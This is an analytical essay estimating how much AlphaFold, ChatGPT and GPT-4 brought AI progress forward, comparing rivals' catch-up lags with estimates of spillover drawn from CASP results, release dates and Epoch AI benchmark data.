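The contest scores provide a way to estimate how much DeepMind sped up progress without relying on how fast others copied it. *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (AlQuraishi, 2018) reports that scores on the hardest proteins hardly moved for about ten years before 2012, then rose in the next two rounds as researchers learned to use mutations that occur together. AlQuraishi took the average gain per round from 2012 to 2016 and projected it forward to 2018, the year DeepMind first competed. The runner-up's score matched the projection almost exactly,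 while the first AlphaFold's gain was about 1.8 times the average.

AlQuraishi also considered what would have happened in 2018 without DeepMind. One group had better predictions of distances, another had better software for turning predictions into shapes, and combining the two might have produced a similar jump by 2020. On that speculative view, the first AlphaFold arrived about two years early. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that other groups had passed its 2018 performance by CASP14, within two years. In this case, the catch-up lag was a tolerable estimate of how much sooner the advance came because of DeepMind.

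AlphaFold 2 was much further ahead. It scored 244.0 points in the official CASP14 ranking, reproduced in *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*, and the Baker laboratory scored 92.1. The points reflect how far each group stood above the field, so a score 2.6 times as high does not mean 2.6 times the accuracy. AlphaFold 2's median error was 1.6 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). In 2018 AlQuraishi had expected a median error of 4 ångströms by 2022, and he judged the CASP14 runner-up to be about where that forecast would put it.

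AlQuraishi had not expected most predictions to score above 90 until the late 2020s, which would make AlphaFold 2 about seven to nine years early. But he had not written this forecast down before the result, so hindsight may have affected it. Soon after CASP14, he told a friend that academics would have needed ten years to match DeepMind, while the friend thought they would have needed two. After reading the paper, AlQuraishi settled on at least five to six years.

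That is eight to ten times the lag of 7.5 months, but the comparison mixes two standards. RoseTTAFold got most shapes right, and AlQuraishi had expected the field to reach roughly that level by 2022 anyway. His five to six years are for matching AlphaFold 2 in full, which the clones did after about 20 months. Since the pull-forward is the lag plus the spillover, each standard implies its own spillover:

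| Standard | Catch-up lag | Pull-forward, by AlQuraishi's estimates | Implied spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall shape right | 7.5 months (RoseTTAFold) | about 24 months | about 16 months |
| Details right too | about 20 months (OpenFold, Uni-Fold) | at least 60 months | at least 40 months |

The first row is rougher than the second, because RoseTTAFold's score and AlQuraishi's forecast use different scales. In both rows the pull-forward is about three times the lag. But two well-informed people looked at the same contest results and disagreed by a factor of five, and the friend's estimate of two years would reduce the second row's spillover to only four months.

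The forecast depends heavily on where the trend line starts. AlQuraishi started his when progress was unusually fast, but a line that started in the flat decade would have put AlphaFold 2's level implausibly far in the future. His estimate of five to six years also covers only academics. Another company might have got there sooner, and Facebook was already working on one of the ingredients.

The runner-up, the Baker laboratory, is also an imperfect baseline because it had learned from the first AlphaFold. AlQuraishi attributes much of the laboratory's progress between the 2018 and 2020 contests to that earlier system. This matters only when estimating what would have happened if DeepMind had never worked on proteins. For that estimate, the runner-up's 2020 score is too high, and AlphaFold 2 was even further ahead of its time than the comparison suggests.

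The biggest difficulty is that it's hard to predict from a trend when somebody will have the right idea. AlQuraishi thought he understood the problem well, but his forecast was still off by years. Baek and Baker (2022) joke in *Deep learning and protein structure modeling* that forecasts of the field's progress are much less accurate than the programs' predictions of protein shapes.

### Why later contests cannot settle it

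The next contests don't show how long other groups would have needed to reach AlphaFold 2's accuracy with their own methods, because most groups did not carry on with those methods. *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* (Simpkin, Mesdaghi and colleagues, 2023) ranked 118 groups on single proteins in the 2022 contest and found that most of the best groups used AlphaFold 2 in some way. The best method that did not use it, RoseTTAFold2, came 28th. RoseTTAFold2 was the successor to the program that Baek and Baker had built from DeepMind's ideas, so it was independent only in that it did not run DeepMind's program.

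Some older methods were still used alongside AlphaFold 2. One leading group used AlphaFold 2's predictions to guide its own simulation software, and another chose between those predictions and a second program's. Neither result shows what the older method could have done alone. The groups had good reason to switch, since Elofsson found that AlphaFold 2 with its standard settings outperformed more than half of the competitors.

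AlQuraishi had anticipated this in December 2020. He wrote that once somebody has solved a problem, it is hard to justify solving it another way, and he worried that DeepMind's speed would stop other ideas from developing. AlphaFold 2 did not necessarily hold the field back, because groups that switched got accurate predictions sooner than they would have on their own. But we can no longer know when their own methods would have succeeded. CASP13, in 2018, was the last round in which DeepMind's participation in the contest could not have influenced other groups' entries.

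Waiting for a new independent method would not help much. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that by CASP16, in 2024, the large majority of methods included some version of AlphaFold. Scores for single proteins had almost stopped rising, probably because the experiments are not precise enough to reveal further improvement.

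AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind released in May 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to other kinds of molecule. DeepMind did not open the code at first and barred commercial use. MIT News reports that this set off a race to build a version that companies could use. MIT researchers, who had started from the same approach as AlphaFold 3, released such a version, Boltz-1, in November 2024, about six months later. Science News reported that the makers of OpenFold followed with OpenFold3 in October 2025, 17 months after AlphaFold 3.

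The MIT team's six-month lag is a little shorter than RoseTTAFold's, but the team was copying a published method in a field that already knew AlphaFold 2 well, while Baek's team had only a talk to go on. There is also less evidence of how early AlphaFold 3 was. At CASP16 it comfortably beat every competing group at predicting how small, drug-like molecules attach to proteins, but that was the first round in which drug companies had supplied test sets for the task, and there was no long record of earlier scores to extrapolate from.

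## ChatGPT: rivals that had similar systems but had not released them

Unlike the scientists who followed AlphaFold 2, who had to work out how to build something like it, several of OpenAI's rivals already had chatbots when ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022 but had decided not to release them. Two of these rivals launched within four months, but it is hard to say how much of that time they spent on engineering and how much on changing their minds.

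### Who already had a chatbot

Google announced LaMDA, a language model for conversation, in May 2021, but eighteen months later it had let the public try only a few restricted demonstrations. In September 2022 its sister company DeepMind published a paper on Sparrow, a chatbot it had trained with human feedback, but did not release the chatbot.

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, had an early version of Claude before ChatGPT's release. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) dates its training to the spring of 2022. According to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, the company finished it that summer, about three months before ChatGPT came out. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, held Claude back because he feared starting a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems, and Anthropic used it for safety research instead. NDTV reported that he gave the same reason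 on a podcast in 2026. These accounts all date from after ChatGPT's success, when having been early and cautious made Anthropic look good, but they agree with one another.

Meta had released a chatbot, BlenderBot, to the public some months before ChatGPT, and it flopped. ChatGPT was the first chatbot of its kind that very large numbers of people wanted to use.

OpenAI had not planned to launch ChatGPT in autumn 2022. *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Picciano, 2023) reproduces a New York Times column in which Kevin Roose reported that the company had meant to release GPT-4, a stronger model, in early 2023 along with a few chatbots. In mid-November executives changed their minds. Some worried that a rival would release a chatbot first, and thought that feedback on an older model would help them improve the new one. Staff updated an unreleased chatbot built on an improved GPT-3,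 and ChatGPT came out thirteen days later. Roose relied on current and former employees who asked for anonymity, and OpenAI declined to comment.

Nobody at OpenAI seems to have expected much from ChatGPT. Its president, Greg Brockman, predicted "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes", according to a news account quoted in *Cage match in valley 2* (2023). More than a million people used ChatGPT in the first five days. Two months later it had over 30 million users, according to two of Roose's sources. Many reports gave 100 million, but Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, trusts the smaller number more because the larger one came from a firm that estimates traffic partly through browser extensions.

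It isn't clear which rival OpenAI's executives were worried about. One online commenter guessed, with about 30% confidence and no supporting documents, that somebody had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude and that this helped prompt ChatGPT. If so, Anthropic's unreleased system sped up OpenAI's release, and Amodei's caution did less to prevent a race than he had hoped.

### Lags of two to four months

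The rivals' launches came close together:

| Event | Date | Months after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Google announces Bard | 6 February 2023 | 2.2 |
| Microsoft opens a preview of Bing's chatbot | 7 February 2023 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic releases Claude | 14 March 2023 | 3.4 |
| OpenAI releases GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 3.4 |
| Google opens Bard to its first users | 21 March 2023 | 3.6 |

Bing has the shortest lag, but its chatbot ran on OpenAI's technology, so its lag shows how quickly Microsoft could build a product around a partner's model. Claude was the first independent rival, released 3.4 months after ChatGPT. That figure understates the lag to general access, because Anthropic at first admitted only customers who applied. Bing and Bard also had waiting lists.

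Cottier estimates that it takes about four months to go from an idea to a published model, so lags this short suggest that the rivals had started before ChatGPT was released. The rivals' own accounts confirm that they had.

Accounting for how long each developer held its system back can reverse the order. If Anthropic finished Claude at the end of August 2022, it waited about six and a half months to release it. Subtracting that from the public lag of 3.4 months gives −3.1, so Claude was ready about three months before ChatGPT's release. But OpenAI also had an unreleased chatbot, and Roose does not say when it first worked. If it had existed for more than three months by launch day, OpenAI was ahead. Anthropic may also have improved Claude substantially before March, in which case the system it withheld was weaker than the one it released.

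ChatGPT still affected release dates. In March 2023 Anthropic explained that it had started to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. OpenAI had done more than anyone else to narrow it. ChatGPT's launch could therefore bring Claude's release forward without Anthropic copying anything, because it removed one of Anthropic's reasons for waiting. This spillover made public releases earlier but may have had almost no effect on when rivals had similar systems internally. If OpenAI and everyone else had held back, Anthropic might have kept Claude private for much longer, but it didn't say when it would have released it.

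Google's reasons for waiting had more to do with quality. Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company had not got its chatbot "to a level where you could put it out" and have people accept it as a Google product, according to NDTV's *We were working on chatbot too*. He said it still had a lot of issues and would have been risky to release. Google's willingness to release a chatbot therefore depended partly on its ability to build a better one. A start-up can release a chatbot that sometimes invents facts or insults people, and apologise. A company whose main business is giving people reliable search results might need a better chatbot before releasing one. So part of Google's lag was engineering work to meet a higher standard than ChatGPT had met.

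### Was Google six months away?

A commenter on *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* guessed that Google and others had been only about six months from their own releases. Counting from ChatGPT's launch, that would put Google's release at the end of May 2023. Google was hurrying and opened Bard ten weeks before then. If the guess is right, ChatGPT sped up Google's release by about 2.4 months, and the pull-forward relative to Google is six months, the sum of a 3.6-month lag and a 2.4-month spillover.

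Pichai's own estimate is similar. City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round* reports that he told the Dreamforce technology conference that in "a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". He is well placed to know, but he also has an obvious reason to say that Google was close behind. Google had also had LaMDA for eighteen months without turning it into a public product. Without a competitor to force a decision, it could have put off the release for much longer, even if only a few months of work remained.

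Google also had trouble deciding what the product was for. On 3 March, eighteen days before Bard opened, *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* (Mollman, 2023) reported that staff were questioning the project and that its head had told them Bard was "a collaborative A.I. service" and "not search". A company with a settled plan to launch that spring would probably have answered these questions earlier.

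The commenter who accused OpenAI of using up three to seven years was more doubtful about Google, and in the same discussion gave it a 50% chance of producing a ChatGPT competitor before 2024 and a 90% chance before 2025. Bard was already public, so the commenter apparently did not think it counted. By that stricter standard, the commenter's estimate implies an even chance that the lag would exceed 13 months.

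Six months is a reasonable guess for Google, though it could easily be too short. That guess applies only if OpenAI would otherwise have released no chatbot at all. Under its original plan, OpenAI would have released GPT-4 and some chatbots in early 2023. GPT-4 came out 3.4 months after ChatGPT, so the executives' decision in November brought the first hugely popular chatbot forward by about three and a half months at most, unless feedback from ChatGPT's users also made GPT-4 ready sooner. If the executives were right that a rival was about to launch, the decision brought it forward by even less.

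Amodei's decision to hold Claude back had the opposite effect, and one can estimate its size in the same way. If Anthropic had released Claude as soon as it was ready, the public could have had a chatbot like ChatGPT about three months earlier. But given what happened to BlenderBot, too few people might have noticed it to start a race.

### Money and staff after ChatGPT

ChatGPT had a clearer effect on what companies did with their money and staff. Google's management declared a "code red". City AM, citing The New York Times, reports that Pichai moved several teams onto AI, and Roose wrote that the company was fast-tracking many AI products, with more than a dozen tools on the way. AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety* concludes that ChatGPT "probably pushed others to deployment". Google already had a chatbot in preparation, so the code red explains the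 speed and scale of its effort but not why the effort began.

Microsoft's investment is the largest sum people attribute to ChatGPT, and also the least certain case. Microsoft reached a $10 billion deal with OpenAI in January 2023, less than two months after the launch. But it had already invested $1 billion in 2019, and The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2022 that the two companies were in advanced talks about another investment. ChatGPT may have raised the amount or sped up the signing, but some of the $10 billion would have arrived without it, so it is wrong to count the whole sum as induced investment.

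The same caution applies to Anthropic. In early February 2023, Roose listed its reported talks to raise $300 million among the signs that the race was heating up. But Anthropic had already raised large sums. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Anthropic* records a 2022 funding round led by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX put in $500 million, according to Perrigo. The timeline also records new funding in December 2022, so soon after ChatGPT's release that negotiations had probably begun before it. Investors in the later round might therefore have put in money even without ChatGPT.

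Companies further from the field provide better evidence. The news site BuzzFeed agreed to use OpenAI's technology for lists and quizzes, and its share price more than doubled. It seems unlikely that investors would have reacted so strongly to a similar deal in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT's release. The Chinese search company Baidu was preparing a chatbot for March, and Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* describes Chinese technology companies rushing to build their own. But Baidu had large language models before ChatGPT, so it too may have been partly ready.

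Almost none of this money could have affected the lags in the table. Google and Anthropic had already trained their models, and a deal signed in January came too late to fund a chatbot released in March. Investment prompted by ChatGPT would take longer to have an effect, because companies must buy chips, hire people and train new models. If it did speed up AI, the effect would appear in the release dates of later systems.

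### The argument over $10 billion

In early 2023, two people who both worried about AI moving too fast argued about how large that effect might be. Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's research on training language models with human feedback until he left at the start of 2021, published a defence of that research in January 2023. He thought it had done little to make AI more profitable. He argued that imitating good examples worked nearly as well, and that other developers would have adopted human feedback sooner or later.

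Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed. His best guess was that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, on top of the effects of GPT-3, because it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He later explained that he expected most of the increase to come from Google's internal spending and the rest of the industry, so the figure is separate from Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI. He also credited most of ChatGPT's success to human feedback, which he saw as the only substantial difference between it and GPT-3.

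Christiano thought that other differences mattered more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk to ordinary users, made it easy to try, and launched it when most people did not realise how far language models had come since GPT-3. He wrote that public perception would have caught up anyway, probably by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He thought the launch should be judged by how much spending it had brought forward and by how long, though he could see why someone would call it a destructive decision.

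His point changes the calculation a lot. If ChatGPT raised spending by $10 billion a year, but GPT-4 would have had the same effect 3.4 months later, then ChatGPT's release added only about $3 billion. Habryka's figure is easier to defend if the release permanently changed the level of spending, for example by starting a rivalry between Google and Microsoft that GPT-4 alone would not have started.

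They also disagreed about whether a rival could have had a comparable product without human feedback. Habryka said that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own system for using human feedback, except Anthropic, which he left out because it had many of the same people as OpenAI. DeepMind's Sparrow is a second exception, but Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's language-model work on human feedback, helped build it. So neither exception is good evidence of progress independent of OpenAI.

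Habryka thought Bing's chatbot supported his view. It behaved so erratically after its launch that he called it economically unviable, and he cited another writer's guess that its makers had trained it with the next best method after human feedback. If the guess is right, a company without human feedback could build a chatbot but not one it could comfortably sell, and some of the unreleased systems of 2022 were further from matching ChatGPT than they looked. One erratic product is weak evidence for this, especially since nobody in the discussion knew how its makers had trained it.

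Christiano also objected that Habryka's way of assigning credit would add up to far more than the total. OpenAI's existence, Google's leadership, Microsoft's willingness to invest and the invention of the transformer (the network design behind these models) had all affected AI investment, and they could not all have caused most of it. He then partly withdrew this objection, because variances add up rather than effects. If AI investment typically varies by $100 billion (its standard deviation), a hundred independent causes can each move it by $10 billion, since 100 × 10² = 100².

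### From dollars to weeks

Habryka and Christiano came closer to agreeing once Habryka explained that he was counting all AI investment, including spending inside large companies. He put the 2023 total at $200 billion to $500 billion. An extra $10 billion is 2–5% of that, which Christiano was happy to accept. Christiano guessed that 2–5% more total investment might bring forward AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human intellect) by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He guessed that the ChatGPT release as a whole, including its other effects, brought AGI forward by one to four weeks.

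In this estimate, billions of dollars speed up progress so little because investment was already growing fast. If spending doubles every year, it grows by 2% in about a week and a half and by 5% in just under four weeks. A permanent increase of 2–5% therefore puts the industry ahead by about one and a half to four weeks. Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks is a little lower, which makes sense if extra money brings diminishing returns.

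Habryka's total may have been too high. Another participant calculated that if four large companies each invested $50 billion, each could hire about 55,000 people for AI, when their entire workforces numbered roughly 100,000 to 200,000. This person thought $50 billion was more plausible for all the major companies together. Adding the $100 billion Habryka allowed for start-ups and new organisations gives $150 billion. The extra $10 billion is then nearly 7% of the total, which is about five weeks of growth with spending doubling every year.

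Habryka accepted the percentages but not the conclusion. He expected a good part of ChatGPT's $10 billion to go directly towards AGI, whereas much other AI investment goes into applications that do little to bring it closer. He therefore multiplied this money by three to five, though he was very unsure of the multiplier. The same adjustment turns Christiano's one to two weeks into 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka's own estimate was 8 to 16 weeks, because he also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race and thought that extra investment in one year would lead to more in later years. He raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after a report that it had 100 million users, the figure that Willison distrusted.

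Most of the remaining disagreement between Christiano and Habryka is about how technology develops. Christiano said he tends to give more weight to fundamentals, while Habryka sees more chance in the outcome. A popular product changes the timing of progress very little if progress depends mainly on cheaper computing and accumulating research, but one launch can matter a great deal if progress depends on whether a few large companies decide to compete. Google's code red is some evidence for Habryka's view, and the chatbots that rivals already had are some evidence for Christiano's.

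Both estimates concern AGI, not chatbots. If the November decision brought the first hugely popular chatbot forward by 15 weeks, Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks implies that it brought AGI forward by between 7% and 27% of that time. Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks implies at least half of that time, and perhaps all of it.

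## GPT-4: a lead of about a year

OpenAI had already trained GPT-4, a stronger model, when it rushed out ChatGPT in November 2022. It released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and rivals took about a year to match it.

In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that GPT-4 had held first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it. The ECI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score per model. OpenAI's o1 had the next-longest lead, at 98 days. From Claude 3 Opus to June 2026, 17 models took first place, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

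Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's lead by a tiny margin, scoring 126.9 against 125.8 for the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The uncertainty in each score is several times larger than that difference. OpenAI's June 2023 update of GPT-4 scores four points below the March version. The opinions of people who used both models are better evidence that Anthropic had caught up. Willison (2024), in *The GPT-4 barrier has finally been broken*, wrote that almost everyone who spent serious time with language models had considered GPT-4 the most capable, and that careful evaluators he knew were calling Claude 3 Opus the first model to clearly beat it.

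### The lags for Google, Anthropic and Meta

Epoch AI dates the end of GPT-4's lead to 29 February 2024, the date in Claude 3 Opus's version name. Anthropic released Opus on 4 March, so the public lag was 356 days. The table also gives the lags for Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run.

| Event | Date | Months after GPT-4's release | Months after GPT-4 finished training |
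|---|---|---|---|
| Google announces Gemini Ultra | 6 December 2023 | 8.8 | 16 |
| Google opens Gemini Ultra to the public | 8 February 2024 | 10.9 | 18 |
| Anthropic releases Claude 3 Opus | 4 March 2024 | 11.7 | 19 |
| Meta releases Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 16.3 | 23 |

It is debatable whether Gemini Ultra matched GPT-4. Willison listed four models that were close to GPT-4 or better and wrote that there had been none a month earlier. His list includes Google's next model, Gemini 1.5, but not Ultra. Google announced Gemini 1.5 on 15 February 2024, a week after making Ultra available, so Google's lag is about 11 months by either model.

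Llama 3.1 405B scored three points higher than GPT-4. Six weeks earlier, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, also an open-weight model, had come within half a point of GPT-4. Open-weight models therefore took 15 or 16 months to catch up with GPT-4.

The last column of the table measures each lag from August 2022, when OpenAI says GPT-4 finished training, seven months before its release. These longer lags exaggerate OpenAI's lead, because they compare the end of OpenAI's training with the dates its rivals' models became public. Anthropic must also have spent some time testing Claude 3 Opus after training it. If it spent three months, the lag between the two models' training end dates was about 16 months (11.7 + 7 − 3). If it spent seven months, as OpenAI did, that lag was 11.7 months, the same as the lag between the public releases.

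The August model was also unfinished. OpenAI staff described six more months of training for safety and ease of use (Fortune, 2023). Bing's chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4, and its erratic behaviour in February 2023 suggests this work was hard to get right. If Bing counts as GPT-4's first public appearance, every lag measured from the release grows by five weeks.

### How much computing it took

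GPT-4 was the first model whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. That is nearly 70 times as much as GPT-3. Epoch AI has also estimated the training compute of the models that first came close to GPT-4:

| Model | Training compute (10²⁵ FLOP) | Main basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 | Chips used and length of training |
| Gemini Ultra | 5.0 | Chips used and benchmark scores |
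| Mistral Large | 1.1 | Cost of training |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 | Benchmark scores |
| Inflection-2.5 | 1.0 | Developer's statements |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 | Size of the model and its training data |

All five rivals used at least about half as much computing as GPT-4, which suggests that nobody had found a way to match it with much less. The figure for Claude 3 Opus is weak support because Epoch AI estimated it from the model's benchmark scores, so any model that scored as well as GPT-4 would get a similar estimate. When Epoch AI tried the method on models whose training compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The figure for Llama 3.1 405B is much more reliable.

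In the summer of 2023 most rivals were far below this scale. Epoch AI's rough estimate for Claude 2, which Anthropic released that July, is about a fifth of GPT-4's training compute. Llama 2, which Meta released a week later, used about a twenty-sixth. Anthropic needed to quadruple its training compute for Claude 3 Opus, and Meta increased its own nearly fiftyfold in a year. To scale up like this, a developer has to buy or rent thousands of chips, get them to work together, and wait months for the training run to finish, so reading a rival's paper isn't enough.

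### When Google and Anthropic began

Google had plenty of chips, but two research groups were sharing them. Google Brain was building the PaLM models while DeepMind worked on its own. Jeff Dean, who led much of Google's AI research, recalled in a 2026 interview that he had written a half-page memo arguing that it was silly to divide ideas and computing this way (The Transcript Desk, *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*). Oriol Vinyals, another leader of Gemini, said in the same interview that he believed the project had started in early 2023.

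Google merged the two groups on 20 April 2023, and Sundar Pichai said the change would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" (Alba and Love, 2023). Three weeks later, at its annual developer conference, Google said Gemini was already in training. A project of this size could hardly have gone from nothing to a training run in three weeks, so work on Gemini probably began before the merger, even though Google (2024) describes it as the merged team's first mission, which seems to put the start in April. Vinyals's date is more believable, although he was speaking from memory three years later.

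If he is right, Gemini began after ChatGPT's release and at about the same time as GPT-4's. GPT-4 may have influenced the project but is unlikely to have caused it. ChatGPT may well have caused it, since it had prompted the code red at Google a few weeks before.

Anthropic's dates are harder to establish because the company has not said when it began training Claude 3. In spring 2023, TechCrunch obtained an Anthropic pitch deck describing a planned model called "Claude-Next". Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI* reports that the model was to be ten times as capable as the strongest AI at the time and would cost a billion dollars over 18 months. The deck estimated its training compute at around 10²⁵ FLOP. Claude 3 Opus came out 11 months later and fits that compute figure, so it may be the model Anthropic was raising money for, though it was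 nowhere near ten times as capable as GPT-4.

Anthropic's funding arrived in stages:

- Google invested $300 million at the end of 2022, for about 10% of the company. The deal became public only in February 2023, when Mollman (2023), in *Google is investing $300M in an OpenAI challenger*, was among those who covered it.
- Anthropic raised another $300 million on 9 March 2023, five days before GPT-4's release, according to figures from the data firm PitchBook in Fast Company Middle East. By then it had raised at least $1 billion in total.
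- A further round followed in May 2023.
- Amazon agreed in September 2023 to invest up to $4 billion, as Fortune (2023) reported.

Amazon's money came less than six months before Claude 3 Opus, so it could have paid for only the last part of the work. Anthropic may not have needed it for the training run. Epoch AI quotes Dario Amodei as saying that the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and it estimates that this model used more than twice as much training compute as Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic could have paid for a run of that size from what it had raised in 2022. But the final run is only part of the cost. OpenAI spent about four times as much on all of GPT-3's computing as on its final run. A company is also more willing to spend its savings if it expects to raise more.

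Google's stake in Anthropic also means that the first two developers to match GPT-4 were not fully independent. In early 2023 Anthropic chose Google as its cloud provider, so Google supplied a competitor with chips as well as money. If Google had been less worried about OpenAI, Anthropic as well as Google might have taken longer to match GPT-4.

### What OpenAI revealed

OpenAI told its rivals much less about GPT-4 than it had about GPT-3. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) confirms that GPT-4 is a transformer, and that OpenAI trained it to predict text from public and licensed data and then fine-tuned it with human feedback. The report gives no further details about the model, including its size, hardware, training compute, training method or how OpenAI put the data together. It cites competition and safety as reasons.

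OpenAI's staff were almost as guarded in conversation. According to Fortune, Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, spoke of a "recipe for producing magic". His colleague Jakub Pachocki was a little more specific, attributing GPT-4's greater accuracy partly to a larger model and more training data, which anyone who believed in scaling laws would have guessed.

OpenAI's secrecy kept outsiders from knowing GPT-4's scale for a while. TechCrunch described the 10²⁵ FLOP in Anthropic's deck as several orders of magnitude more than the largest models of the day had used, when GPT-4 had already used about twice that amount. But Anthropic and Google don't seem to have needed OpenAI's figures to decide how large a model to build. Anthropic had arrived at roughly the right scale for its own model, and if Epoch AI's estimate for Ultra is right, Google trained it with more than twice GPT-4's compute.

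The release was more informative than the report. Rivals could see how well a model of this kind could do on hard examinations, and so what they had to beat. As paying customers, they could question GPT-4, study its answers and perhaps train on them. In the report, OpenAI also said it had predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. This was reassuring for a company about to spend tens of millions of dollars on one training run, even without details of how GPT-4 was trained.

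### How early was GPT-4?

The pull-forward is the catch-up lag plus the spillover (A = L + S). The lag is 11 months for Google and 12 for Anthropic, and the disagreement is about the size of the spillover.

If Google was already on course, S is zero and GPT-4 came 11 or 12 months early. The dates favour this view, because Gemini was in training eight weeks after GPT-4's release and Google had probably begun preparing the run before that release. GPT-4 could still have helped with later work, such as choosing tests and the final training on human feedback.

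Someone who thinks GPT-4 shortened the wait can add the months saved to the lag. Cottier's best guess was that GPT-3 saved Google and DeepMind six months, mainly by convincing them that larger models were worth the money. By 2023 they no longer needed convincing, so six months is a generous upper limit for GPT-4. With S between one and six months, the pull-forward is 12 to 18 months.

A third view is that ChatGPT deserves the credit, because the merger at Google and much of the new money at Anthropic followed its success. On this view, rivals needed a year because they started only when ChatGPT alarmed them or brought them funding. But this doesn't increase the speedup from GPT-4 itself. If OpenAI had launched ChatGPT and never built GPT-4, Google would still have merged its teams and Anthropic would still have found investors. The extra months of speedup should be credited to the two releases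 together.

Google's earlier models give a rough idea of how many months that might be. It published PaLM in April 2022 and PaLM 2 in May 2023. At the same pace, its next model would have come in June 2024, four months after it opened Gemini Ultra to the public. With its chips still divided between two groups, Google might not have matched GPT-4 with that model and might have needed until early 2025 to do so. S is then 4 to 12 months.

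| View | L | S | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals were already on course | 11–12 | 0 | 11–12 |
| GPT-4 showed them the target | 11–12 | 1–6 | 12–18 |
| ChatGPT set off the rival projects (both releases together) | 11–12 | 4–12 | 15–24 |

The full range is therefore 11 to 24 months. For GPT-4 alone, the lower part of the range is more likely, perhaps 12 to 14 months, because Google's project was under way so soon. These figures use public dates. Using internal dates would make them a few months longer if Google and Anthropic took less time than OpenAI between training and release.

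The timing of the rival models is a reason to take the third view seriously. The four models on Willison's list came from Google, Mistral, Anthropic and Inflection, and appeared between 15 February and 7 March 2024. Four developers working to their own schedules would be unlikely to finish within three weeks of one another, so something probably prompted them all to start at about the same time. It could have been ChatGPT, GPT-4 or a new generation of Nvidia chips, although Google mostly uses its own chips.

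Mistral is the clearest case of a developer that owed its progress to the boom. Its founders started the company in spring 2023, after GPT-4 came out, and released Mistral Large less than a year later. Mistral Large did not quite match the original GPT-4, scoring five points lower on the ECI. OpenAI's releases may have brought Mistral's model forward by years, but this does not affect the pull-forward, because Google would have reached GPT-4's level before Mistral anyway.

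There is also some evidence that GPT-4 was not unusually early relative to the longer trend. The evaluator METR measures AI models by their "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI notes that GPT-4's horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. Given the models' release dates, the horizon doubled about every six and a half months before GPT-4 and about every six months after it. The jump in March 2023 was therefore large mostly because OpenAI had waited nearly three years since GPT-3. This is still consistent with GPT-4 having brought progress forward by a year, since OpenAI's own models largely set the early part of the trend and rivals could have been a year behind it throughout.

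### Why leads became shorter

A fall from 352 days to seven weeks looks dramatic, but much of it comes from what Epoch AI was counting. It measured how long each model stayed first, and a model can lose first place to its own developer. GPT-5, for instance, led for 61 days until OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro, which scores half a point more. No rival passed GPT-5 for 103 days. Using Epoch AI's scores to find the first rival that matched each model gives a fairer comparison with GPT-4:

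| Model | Released | First rival with at least the same score | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus | 356 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Grok 4 | 84 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 84 |

These lags are two to three and a half months, so lags have fallen about fourfold since GPT-4, rather than sevenfold. The last one may be too long, because Epoch AI has no score for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Others may be too short, because Epoch AI counts even the smallest increase in score. It says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

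The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* offers two readings of Epoch AI's chart: GPT-4 was an outlier that rivals needed a long time to match, and competition has since become much fiercer, with developers taking faster but smaller steps. Smaller steps shorten lags even if rivals are no better at catching up, because a developer that releases a model every two months rather than every two years gives them less to match each time. Each release then speeds up progress only a little, so adding up the effects of a year's releases is more informative than looking at any one.

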